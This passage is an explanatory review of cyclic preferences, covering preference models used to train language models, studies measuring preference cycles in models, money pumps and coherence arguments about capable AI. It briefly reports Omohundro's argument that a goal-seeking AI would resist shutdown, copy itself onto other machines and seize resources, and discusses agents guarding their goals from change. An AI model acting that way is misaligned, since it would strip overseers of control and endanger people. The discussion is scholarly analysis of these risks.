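where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The same form holds if some responses tend to rank higher than others, as long as the difference in their appeal stays within fixed limits.

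These results come from models of opinion, not from counts of the data developers collect, and Liu and colleagues assume that every person has a strict ranking. A cycle also counts no matter which responses form it. A thousand responses may well include three mediocre ones that form a cycle, which does no harm if the system never gives them. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them all, so the Nash policy always gives the fourth.

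The choice of response depends more on whether any one response beats all the others. Liu and colleagues prove that the Nash policy randomises if and only if none does. When three people rank n responses at random, the chance of such a winner shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so it roughly halves when the number of responses quadruples. Liu and colleagues welcome the randomising as a way of preserving minority opinions, since a policy that maximises a reward without any penalty tends to settle on a single response. The protection is limited, because if there are only two responses and 51 per cent of people prefer the first, the Nash policy always gives the first.

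### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Huang and colleagues propose a model that divides people's preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model scores a pair of responses as

s(y, y′) = [r(y) − r(y′)] + vᵀWv′.

The first term is an ordinary difference in reward, and the second is the General Preference Model. This decomposition relies on a theorem that any such game splits in exactly one way into a transitive part, which comes from a ranking, and a cyclic part, in which every option does equally well on average. With strengths 1, 2 and 3, averaging each row of the earlier table gives −2/3 for A and 1/3 each for B and C. The differences between these averages form the transitive part, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

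| Preference | Strength | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| B over C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C over A | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The transitive part ranks B and C equally and A below them, as the reward model did for the twelve people. In the cyclic part, each option beats the next by the same margin, as in rock-paper-scissors.

With separate terms, the model can easily represent a response that beats every member of a cycle by giving it a high enough reward. On artificial preferences of this form, the hybrid learned to identify the best response faster than the General Preference Model did, and reached a higher final accuracy. Huang and colleagues then trained all three kinds of model on about 80,000 real comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2, in which a model has to pick the best of four responses.

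| Model trained | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The figures are average accuracies for the best-scoring version of each model. The gains of 1.23 and 0.85 points over the next best model are small, and removing individual design features changed the scores by similar amounts, sometimes raising them. The gains also do not show that the comparisons contained cycles, because a model can pick the best of four responses from a ranking alone. The hybrid may instead have gained from its extra flexibility. The separation was also incomplete in practice. It requires the lists v to average zero, but for one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), which suggests that the cyclic term had absorbed part of the ranking.

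Huang and colleagues also used the hybrid to train language models by self-play, giving the transitive part more weight early on and the cyclic part more weight later. With Gemma-2B-it as the preference model, the trained model won 46.8 per cent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts on which a GPT model judges the answers, compared with 42.1 per cent after training with the General Preference Model and 40.9 per cent with Bradley–Terry. On AlpacaEval 2.0, another test with a GPT judge, the changing weights gave a win rate of 44.75 per cent, 1.75 points higher than fixed weights. But in the third and last round the transitive part still had nearly four times the weight of the cyclic part, so the improvement does not show that learning the cycles helped.

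### Whose preferences are cyclic?

A system trained on cyclic judgements need not have cyclic preferences. Each of the twelve people in the example has a transitive ranking, and only the majorities form a cycle. The preference model represents that cycle, but it only predicts people's judgements and makes no choices. The language model trained against it answers A, B and C with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. These frequencies do not form a cycle and are consistent with indifference among the three. Nothing in the training gives the language model a reason to exchange an A it has already produced for a C.

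The cycle would affect the system's behaviour if the system used the preference model to compare one pair of options at a time. Suppose it drafts responses A, B and C, compares two of them, and then compares the winner with the third. If it compares A and B first, it keeps A and then replaces it with C, but if it compares B and C first, it keeps B and then replaces it with A. Its final answer depends on the order, so an exploiter who controlled the order could choose the answer. If the system made trades in the same way, the exploiter could also charge it for each one.

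Training with a reward model does not guarantee transitive preferences. The reward model's scores rank every response, but training uses them to shape what the language model writes. When offered two options at a time, the language model may still choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Researchers can test for this by offering it the same pairs repeatedly and recording its choices.

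## Do today's language models have intransitive preferences?

Language models sometimes make cyclic choices, but how often depends on the model, the options and the test. In one study, the largest models formed a cycle on fewer than 1 per cent of trios of options. In another, 40 per cent of the sets of moral choices did not fit any single ranking. The difference between the two results is smaller than it looks, because the researchers counted different things as a failure.

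### Cycles when answers vary

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. It may therefore choose A over B on one occasion and B over A on the next, so a cycle found by asking about each pair only once could be due to chance. Researchers instead estimate P(A,B), the probability that the model chooses A when offered A and B. They can ask the same question many times, as psychologists do with people. With some models, they can also calculate P(A,B) directly from the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2", which label the two options.

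Experimenters also have to swap the order of the options, because many models favour either the first or the second position. Suppose a model always picks the first option. If experimenters show each pair once in a random order, its choices will be random and a quarter of trios will form cycles. If they show each pair in both orders and average the results, every probability will be one half and the model will look indifferent. They can't learn how the model ranks the options from either result.

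The studies test for weak stochastic transitivity, strong stochastic transitivity, and a mixture of rankings. When P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least one half, the tests differ only in the minimum they require for P(A,C). That minimum is one half for weak transitivity, the larger of P(A,B) and P(B,C) for strong transitivity, and P(A,B) + P(B,C) − 1 for a mixture. The table gives five possible results.

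| P(A,B) | P(B,C) | P(A,C) | Weak | Strong | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.85 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The agent's usual choices form a cycle only when P(A,C) is 0.4 or 0.1. When P(A,C) is 0.85 or 0.6, the agent usually chooses A over B, B over C and A over C. A utility function fits these usual choices even though strong stochastic transitivity fails.

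A single ranking can produce such a failure if the agent is less sure about some options than others. Suppose the utilities of A, B and C average 2, 1 and 0. B's utility is the same in every choice, while A's and C's vary with standard deviations of about 2.8 and 1. If the variations are independent and normally distributed, the agent chooses A over B 64 per cent of the time, B over C 84 per cent of the time, and A over C 75 per cent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to choose A over C at least 84 per cent of the time. The agent falls short because it is so unsure of A's value, but it still chooses the higher-ranked option more often than not in every pair, so its preferences don't form a cycle.

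Passing the tests doesn't show that an agent has preferences either. An agent that answers every question by tossing a coin chooses each option in a pair with probability one half, so it passes all three tests.

### Fewer cycles in more capable models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model pairs of these events in both orders, asked which state of the world it would prefer, told it to answer only "A" or "B", and pooled the answers from the two orders. They then estimated the chance that a randomly chosen trio of events would form a preference cycle. That chance fell steeply as models scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and was below 1 per cent for the largest models.

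Larger models also gave more decisive answers, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a form of emerging completeness. However, the models had to pick one option each time, even where they might have had a preferential gap, so this result is little evidence of whether their preferences satisfy the completeness axiom.

The models' answers in that study had no consequences for them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models from ten providers carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model saw two questions, used the first line of its response to name the one it would rather answer, and then answered it. In another, it chose between two professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable work, and began the one it had chosen. The experimenters cut off this work after 300 tokens, but the model did not know they would.

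On the questions, more capable models tended to cycle less. The correlation between a model's score on a general intelligence index and the logarithm of its cycle probability was −0.67 (−1 is a perfect downward line and 0 is no linear relation). Position bias complicates this result, because Wang and colleagues counted cycles in the models' raw choices, and some models strongly favoured whichever option was in a particular position. When Llama 3.3 70B chose between two equally attractive professional tasks, the odds of its choosing the first were 257 to 1.

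They checked the effect of this bias by removing every model that would choose a particular position at least 76 per cent of the time when the options were equally attractive. For the questions, this left 14 models and a correlation of −0.60. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, weakened to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. For the professional tasks, 13 models remained and the correlation was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

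Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models because they consider a model incoherent whether its cycles come from position bias or from inconsistent preferences. That is reasonable if the question is whether someone could exploit the model. But a model that always picks the first task on the page isn't ranking the tasks at all, so the filtered results are better evidence about preferences. They support a downward trend on the questions but not on the professional tasks.

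The questions were also fairly easy to rank. Wang and colleagues compared only questions from different categories, and models would typically choose the most popular category over the least popular about 97 per cent of the time. The most popular category came from a list of questions written to elicit the kind of text that models produce when they can write whatever they like. Cycles are unlikely when models prefer some options so strongly to others, and more likely when they like the options about equally.

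### Gambles and portfolios

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's open models Llama 2 and Llama 3. They used Tversky's gambles, which were designed to be close to one another, and gambles from a later experiment on people, in five sets of five. Each model chose between every pair 20 times, ten times in each order, in each of six formats that displayed the odds and the prize differently.

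Song and colleagues tested weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture of rankings separately on each set in each format. They counted a test as failed when a model that allowed any choice probabilities made the data more than about three times as probable as the transitive model did. Only 11 of 600 tests failed, 10 of them mixture tests. All the failures came from versions that Meta had fine-tuned to follow instructions or hold conversations, and 7 came from a single model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the failures occurred when the question gave the odds as a percentage and put a dollar sign before the prize, although the gambles were the same in every format.

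The low failure rate is weaker evidence for coherent preferences than it seems. A model that chose at random, or that always picked the first gamble, would also fit a mixture of rankings once the experimenters pooled both orders. The models also read the odds as numbers, whereas Tversky's students judged them from a disc, so the models had less reason to ignore small differences in probability.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found near-perfect transitivity in a more recent group of twelve models. The models chose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. In a typical question, one portfolio had an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and the other had 12 per cent and 20 per cent. Buchanan and Foster checked whether a model that chose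 A over B and B over C also chose A over C.

The models' choices were less stable in other respects. Moving a portfolio to a different position could change the value a model attached to it. Adding a third portfolio with a lower return and more risk than both the others could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. According to Buchanan and Foster, the order of a model's preferences stays fairly stable while their strength does not, and its choices change only when it is close to indifferent. This pattern is consistent with weak stochastic transitivity but would often violate strong stochastic transitivity, which depends on the size of each probability and not only on whether it exceeds one half.

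### Several rankings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the strong condition and found violations almost everywhere. They studied seven open models with between 7 and 35 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Each model compared every pair from a list of 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks required judgements about which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The other two were factual comparisons of the populations of US cities and the half-lives of radioactive isotopes. The experimenters worded each question four ways, presented each pair in both orders, labelled the options with random letters, and sampled several answers each time.

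For each trio, Chawla and colleagues measured how far P(A,C) fell short of the larger of P(A,B) and P(B,C), counting zero if it didn't. They then estimated how large the average shortfall would be if the model had one ranking plus noise. They scored each item by its average win rate and fitted a curve that predicted the probability of choosing one item over another from only the difference in their scores. The curve could have any shape as long as it never fell as the difference grew. Finally, they simulated choices from this curve to see how much of the shortfall sampling error could explain.

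The real shortfall was larger than the simulated one in nearly every case. It remained larger when the wording and order were fixed, so pooling different versions of a question could not explain the difference. The typical excess ranged from 0.0002, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to 0.092, for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car. For OLMo, P(A,C) was on average about 9 percentage points further below the required level than expected from noise.

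Some of these breaches were cycles. GPT-OSS 20B would usually sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but would sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues do not report how many of the breaches were cycles. Their test also assumes that equal differences in score produce equal probabilities, which is false when the language model is less certain about some items than others. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a model that gives every outcome its own variance, and such a model can breach strong stochastic transitivity without any cycle, as in the example with utilities of 2, 1 and 0. Chawla and colleagues' test therefore rules out a single ranking with the same noise for every item, but not the kind of ranking Mazeika and colleagues used.

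Chawla and colleagues propose a different explanation, in which the language model has several transitive orderings and draws one of them for each answer. To test it, they fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with some chance of choosing by coin toss instead. They summarised each result by the effective number of orderings, which is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight and 2 if two orderings share it equally.

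| Model | Runaway car | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge properly. Values close to five also need care because the mixture could contain at most five orderings. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five.

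A mixture has more parameters than a single ranking, so it will always fit the data at least as well. Chawla and colleagues therefore hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices in those pairs from the rest. The mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. Its advantage was largest on half-lives and the runaway car, and small or absent on jokes and city populations.

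The mixture does not explain all the violations. Gemma 4 31B violated strong stochastic transitivity on the runaway car by more than noise would explain, yet the fit assigned it only one ordering. The same is true of Gemma 3 12B on jokes, city populations and half-lives. Something else must have caused these violations, possibly uneven uncertainty about the items. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several orderings from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

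The factual tasks also show that a model can have several orderings without having several sets of values. Denver is the nineteenth-largest city in the United States. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked it third in two orderings, which together had 41 per cent of the weight, and forty-first in the ordering with the most weight. Trios that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity 13.8 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 5.7 per cent. These orderings seem to reflect confusion about one city, and the same kind of confusion could affect the model's answers about people in front of a car.

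### Moral choices and the effect of averaging

Wasson, Song and colleagues tested larger models on moral questions in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026). They used one-sentence descriptions of someone violating one of seven moral principles from a theory in psychology, including fairness, loyalty and care for people's and animals' physical well-being. There were six groups of seven descriptions, ordered by how serious people had rated them. In one group, a student copies a classmate's exam answers, a boy throws rocks at cows, and a former US general says he would never buy an American product. The models had to say which of two descriptions was morally worse, and they saw each pair within a group in both orders. With five models, this gave 60 sets of 21 choices.

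The experimenters read each probability from the model's first token instead of estimating it from repeated answers. In 36 of the 60 sets (60 per cent), a single ranking agreed with the more probable choice in every pair. Chance would produce far fewer, since only 0.24 per cent of the possible patterns of choice among seven options fit a ranking. Only 8 sets (13 per cent) had a ranking that the model followed with a probability of at least 0.9 in every pair. GPT-5.2 accounted for 6 of those 8, and its choices fitted a ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. DeepSeek V3.2's choices fitted one in 9 of its 12 sets, but none of those 9 met the 0.9 threshold in every pair.

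Only 13 sets, or 22 per cent, fitted a mixture of rankings. This is fewer than fitted a single ranking, which is possible because probabilities such as 1, 1 and 0.6 fit a single ranking but not a mixture. Wasson and colleagues had exact probabilities, so they made no allowance for sampling error and counted even a small breach as a failure, whereas Song and colleagues required substantial evidence before counting a failure. The 22 per cent is therefore not comparable with the high success rates in the gamble tests of either people or Llama models.

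Reversing the order of the descriptions changed either the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. For one group of descriptions, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked a woman swerving her car to run over a squirrel the worst of the seven violations in one order and the second least bad in the other. Each pair contained the same two descriptions in both orders, so the changes can't reflect a moral difference between them.

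These inconsistencies largely disappeared when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 of its sets. Four of the five models then fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. All four ranked physical harm first and disloyalty last, as did most people in an earlier study. Yet the average rankings did not match the ranking in any individual set. The clearest case is Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose average fitted a mixture of rankings although none of its 12 sets did.

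Averaging a model's choice probabilities across sets can hide cycles. Suppose its probabilities for A over B, B over C and A over C are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 in one set, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 in another. Each set contains a strong cycle, and the two run in opposite directions. The averages are all 0.5, which a mixture of rankings fits perfectly. Averaging cannot create a failure of the mixture test, because if every set is a mixture of rankings, their average is one too.

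Averaging can, however, create a cycle even when the answers to each set of questions fit a ranking. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C, and A over C are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set, which gives the ranking ABC, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another, which gives BCA. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. This resembles Condorcet's paradox, with sets of questions in place of voters. Averaging may have contributed to the result for Llama 4 Maverick, the only model whose average did not fit a ranking. Its average violated transitivity on 11 of 35 trios, slightly more than the about 9 that coin tosses would produce.

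An average ranking of principles can usefully summarize a model's answers, but it doesn't show that the model applies that ranking to any particular choice. The descriptions in a group also differed somewhat in severity, with physical harm always rated worse than disloyalty. So a model could rank physical harm first on average because those acts were more severe, regardless of how much weight it gave the principle.

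### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each study counted. Mazeika and colleagues report the share of trios that form a cycle, whereas Wasson and colleagues reject a whole set if any of its 35 trios does. They rejected 24 of 60 sets, or 40 per cent, which shows only that at least 24 of 2,100 trios, or about 1.1 per cent, violated transitivity. The true share of trios could be several times higher, since one misplaced choice can put several trios in a cycle, but it need not be close to 40 per cent. The breaches that Chawla and colleagues found can't be converted into a rate of cycles.

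Researchers also handled order effects differently. Mazeika and colleagues pooled both orders of each pair, which turns a position bias into apparent indifference, while Wang and colleagues left the bias in their count of cycles. Wasson and colleagues kept the orders apart and could see the rankings change. Pooling orders is safer than averaging over different descriptions because the options stay the same, but it still hides that a model's choice depended on the order of the options.

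Capability probably matters too, although the evidence is uneven. Chawla and colleagues used fairly small models, and GPT-5.2 was the most consistent of the five models in the moral study. In the runaway car case, the excess shortfall fell from 0.086 for Gemma 3 12B to 0.033 for the newer and larger Gemma 4 31B, but it rose from 0.039 for Qwen 2.5 14B to 0.086 for Qwen 3.6 35B. The task also matters. A model can rank any number of portfolios using a simple trade-off between return and risk, but there is no obvious formula for comparing cruelty to an animal with cheating in an exam.

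Several experiments took the model's answer before it could reason. Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off in all five models because they needed the probabilities of the first token, and they note that models can reach different conclusions when allowed to elaborate. Reasoning seems to reduce position bias. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on professional tasks, models that reasoned first had, on average, about a quarter of the bias of models that did not. But reasoning does not guarantee consistency. Chawla and colleagues let their reasoning models think before answering, and one of them, OLMo 3 7B, had the largest breaches on every task.

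None of this evidence covers the strongest current models. The most capable models tested by Wang and colleagues were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September, when OpenAI also began to release GPT-6 Astra. The most capable models tested are at least half a year behind, and the models in *Utility Engineering* are more than a year older still. If the trend has continued, the newest models should have fewer cycles, but we can't confirm that from these studies.

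### Would a language model accept losing trades?

Buchanan and Foster warn that if a model's choices formed a cycle, a counterparty could use a money pump to take wealth from the person the model acts for. But all six experiments, including theirs, used separate choices rather than a series of losing trades, so they don't show whether anyone could money-pump a current language model.

A cycle in separate choices would not show that a model would pay to trade around that cycle. In most of these experiments, the model answered each question without a record of its earlier answers. In a series of trades within one conversation, it could read what it had already given up and paid, and might refuse the last trade. It might also prefer A to B but be unwilling to pay anything to exchange B for A. A proper test would start from a cycle that the model repeats when the options in each pair are shown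 in both orders, charge for each trade, and compare a model that sees one offer at a time with one that is shown the whole series in advance.

Order effects could make a model exploitable even if it had no cycle among three options. Suppose it chooses whichever of A and B is listed first. If it held A, a trader who controlled the wording could list B first and offer to swap A for B, then list A first and offer to swap back, charging a fee each time. The model would end up back with A, having paid two fees. Whether it would pay is again unknown, since choosing between two listed options differs from giving up one it already has.

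## Would a capable artificial agent be turned into an expected-utility maximiser?

Some language models sometimes choose in a circle, but several writers on AI predict that no sufficiently capable system will, however its developers build it, because an inconsistent agent wastes things it values. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro seems to have been the first to make this argument. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he claimed that self-improvement makes systems converge on one architecture, the expected-utility maximiser of von Neumann's economics.

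Omohundro (2008) thought that becoming expected-utility maximisers would make artificial agents dangerous. He warned that a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, although nobody had programmed it to do so. A robot that wants to win as many games as possible has a reason to do all of these things. It is harder to predict what a robot with cyclic preferences would do, because a plan that serves one of its preferences may go against another.

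Bales sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. An agent that violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms is exploitable, meaning that some series of choices would lead it to a sure loss.
2. Sufficiently capable agents will not be exploitable.
3. Sufficiently capable agents will therefore satisfy the axioms and act as if they maximised expected utility.

Earlier theorists had listed axioms they thought a rational agent should accept. Omohundro saw no reason why a system with a complicated origin should accept them, and thought it more convincing to show that violating them makes an agent waste resources. Omohundro's *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) defines a vulnerability as anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from its own perspective. His example is a driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley,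 and who wastes time and energy driving round all three.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay for a website of explanatory articles. One of his examples is a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible from a fixed budget. If he pays $1,000,000 for a transplant that saves one life but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three, he could save more lives with the same money. To avoid such waste, he must act as if he put a consistent price on a life, even if he never thinks of one. (The rule can fail when an option is too large for what remains of the budget.)

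The preferences that Allais described provide another example. Suppose someone prefers a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. A coin will be tossed, and if it lands heads, he gets nothing. If it lands tails, he gets the certain million if a switch is at A, or the 90 per cent chance if it is at B. Before the toss, A therefore gives him a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and B a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, so he pays a penny to move the switch from A to B. If the coin lands tails, he pays another penny to move it back. But like the classic money pump, this works only on someone who doesn't look ahead, because if he knew that he would move the switch back, he would leave it at A.

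Yudkowsky describes his examples as intuitive reasons to expect a theorem, not as proofs. He refers readers who want the real argument to the complete class theorem.

### Is there a theorem behind the first premise?

Thornley objected in 2023 that none of the theorems usually cited for the first premise states it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and, later, Leonard Savage identify the preferences that fit expected utility, but they don't show that an agent with other preferences loses anything. Dutch book arguments show how a bookmaker can make a guaranteed profit from someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, but they put no limits on what the person prefers.

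The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, comes closest. It concerns policies, which are rules for choosing actions in the light of observations when the agent does not know the state of the world. One policy dominates another if it does better in some state and worse in none. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the states. Suppose there are two states and three policies:

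| Policy | Utility in state 1 | Utility in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 4 |
| R | 2 | 2 |

Tossing a coin to choose between P and Q gives an expected utility of 2.5 in each state, so it dominates R, which gives 2 in each. The theorem implies that R is not the best policy for any probabilities of the states. If state 1 has probability p, then P has an expected utility of 1 + 3p and Q has one of 4 − 3p, and at least one of these is 2.5 or more whatever p is. P is undominated, and it is the best policy when p is more than one half.

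The theorem therefore supplies probabilities for an agent that already has utilities. Thornley points out that it assumes complete and transitive preferences. If P, Q and R led to outcomes A, B and C in state 1, and the agent's preferences among them formed a cycle, no numbers in that column of the table could represent those preferences. Yudkowsky's hospital example makes a similar assumption. The administrator needs a consistent price because he wants to save as many lives as possible, and that aim already ranks every outcome.

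Thornley also found two problems with Omohundro's own derivation. Omohundro treats his argument against cycles as an argument for transitivity, which is correct only if the agent has no preferential gaps. He also leaves out continuity, and Bales notes that nobody has found a money pump for that axiom. The closest thing to one uses an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but prefers B to any gamble between A and C. Suppose this agent holds a gamble that yields C with a probability of one in a million and A otherwise. It will exchange the gamble for A minus a penny, and would pay the same penny if the risk were one in a billion. The exchange isn't a sure loss, because the gamble might have yielded C, though the price may seem excessive.

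Shah replied that Thornley's objection was mostly about wording. He argued that English summaries of theorems usually leave out some conditions, so writers who cited these theorems did not necessarily think they held without completeness. Thornley reserves the name "coherence theorem" for a result showing that an agent maximises expected utility, assuming only that it avoids dominated strategies. Shah agreed that no such theorem exists, but he found the definition odd and offered his own theorem about prices as a counterexample to Thornley's claim. The two agreed about what the theorems prove but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

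Another critic proposed to fill the gap with more money pumps. Whenever an agent had no preference between two goods, the critic would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a losing cycle. But an agent with no preference can still refuse a swap, and it can decide when to refuse by following the policy of never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. So the first premise is much better supported for cycles of strict preference than for the axioms as a whole. For cycles, the argument depends more on whether anything would make a capable agent remove them.

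### An agent that rewrites itself

Omohundro argued in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that a self-improving agent, because it can examine its own structure, would consider all its possible vulnerabilities and have an incentive to remove them if doing so did not take too many resources. He contrasted it with a bird that took its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and flew into it for hours, every day for a month. Evolution had not removed this weakness because it acts only on situations that animals actually meet. Similarly, competitors in a market put pressure only on weaknesses they are currently exploiting.

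Bales identifies a drawback for an agent with the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A that wants to create a successor with transitive preferences. Each of the six strict rankings of the three options contradicts at least one of the agent's own preferences. The three in the table contradict only one.

| Successor's ranking | Preference it reverses | Swap the successor will pay for |
|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B ≻ C | C ≻ A | C for A |
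| B ≻ C ≻ A | A ≻ B | A for B |
| C ≻ A ≻ B | B ≻ C | B for C |

The original agent would count every swap in the last column as a loss, even if the swap were free. For example, a successor with the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C will pay to exchange C for A, although the original agent would rather keep C.

Dropping a preference instead of reversing it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the successor prefers A to B and B to C but has no preference between A and C. It won't pay to exchange C for A, but it also won't pay to exchange A for C, even though the original agent would want it to. Its preferences are still not transitive, so it still has no utility function. If the agent wants the successor's preferences to be complete and transitive without reversing any of its own, the successor must have A ≽ B ≽ C ≽ A, which makes it indifferent among all three. It would then not pay for any of the exchanges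 that the original agent considered improvements.

The cycle gives no reason to choose one repair over another. If we rename A as B, B as C, and C as A, the cycle stays the same, but each ranking in the table turns into the next. Any argument for one ranking that relied only on the cycle would therefore support the others equally. If some preferences were stronger than others, the agent could reverse the weakest, much as the split cycle rule deletes it, but this would require information about strength that the cycle does not contain.

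The agent can't easily settle the matter by looking at results. Suppose it holds A and is about to face the pump that takes payment at the start, which offers A⁻, then B, then C. If it doesn't change, it will pay the fee and finish with A⁻. Its possible successors would do the following:

- With A ≻ B ≻ C, the successor would refuse every offer and keep A for free.
- With B ≻ C ≻ A, it would refuse A⁻ and take B.
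- With C ≻ A ≻ B, it would refuse A⁻ and B and take C.

The agent prefers A to A⁻, so it has a reason to change. But its preferences among its possible successors form the same cycle as its preferences among the options. It prefers the successor that gets C to the one that gets A, the one that gets A to the one that gets B, and the one that gets B to the one that gets C. It can avoid the fee by picking a successor arbitrarily, but it would rather pay the fee than become the one that gets B.

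Omohundro's account of goals makes self-repair harder to explain. He thinks a self-improving system would protect its utility function, because a successor with different goals would act against the system's current ones. An agent that prefers C to A has the same kind of reason to protect that preference, even if it is part of a cycle. This reason applies if the agent cares whether A, B or C comes about, regardless of who brings it about, as Bales assumes. If the agent cares only about its own choices, it has no such objection to what a separate successor does.

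A self-modifying agent might also change how it chooses without changing its preferences. It could program itself to refuse all three offers and keep A for free, even though it would prefer C at the last offer. Resolute choice is hard to justify to an agent that can reconsider at every step, but an agent that can edit its own code could remove the opportunity to reconsider. It would then avoid the loss without acquiring a utility function over A, B and C.

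Katja Grace asks why an inconsistent agent should want to become more coherent rather than less. It lost its money through trades it regarded as improvements, so it could just as well conclude that the loss was worthwhile. She imagines an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. By alternating between the two rates, it can turn one apple into $2, then into two apples, and so on. It never makes a trade it objects to, yet it could end up with almost any combination of apples and dollars. Such an agent seems to value all these combinations equally, so it could justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more coherent.

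This is less of a problem for an agent with the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. The agent would have to combine its separate preferences into a judgement about the whole series of trades to conclude that the fee was worth paying. That inference relies on transitivity, which the agent's preferences violate. If it compares A and A⁻ directly, it prefers A, so it can recognise the result as a loss. But it still has no reason to give up one preference in the cycle rather than another.

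Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) lists conditions that an agent would have to meet before it corrected its own inconsistent preferences. It would have to detect the inconsistency, which may be difficult if its preferences are not stored in a form it can inspect. The risk of loss from the inconsistency would have to be large enough to matter compared with the agent's other problems. The agent would also have to treat the loss as a reason to become more coherent and be able to change its preferences.

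### Losses without an exploiter

An agent with circular preferences can lose out even if nobody is trying to exploit it, as Omohundro's driver does. One forum commenter imagines an agent with circular preferences about being close to apples, bananas and carrots. If it found all three in one room, it might walk between them for ever.

Looking ahead does not always prevent this. Suppose the agent prefers being by the carrots to being by the apples, the bananas to the carrots, and the apples to the bananas. It starts at the apples, on a one-way circular path that leads to the carrots, then the bananas, then back to the apples. Every minute for an hour, it can walk to the next food or stay put. It cares about where it finishes and, very slightly, about avoiding the effort of walking.

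In the last minute the agent will walk, because it prefers the next fruit to the one beside it. A minute earlier, it can predict this, so it expects to finish two stops further on if it walks and one stop further on if it stays. It prefers the fruit at the second stop to the fruit at the first, so it walks. The same reasoning applies to every earlier minute, since walking always moves its final position one stop further on, to a fruit it prefers. The agent therefore walks for the whole hour, completes 20 laps and finishes at the apples, where it started. The path has the same effect as the exploiter in Rabinowicz's pump, who repeated each offer until the agent accepted.

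We could say instead that the agent enjoys walking, so it used its effort on something it wanted. The commenter accepts that any waste can be redescribed this way, but adds that an agent that uses its time and energy like this competes less well for resources that others want. If so, competition may favour agents without such cycles, even if the walker has not done badly by its own standards.

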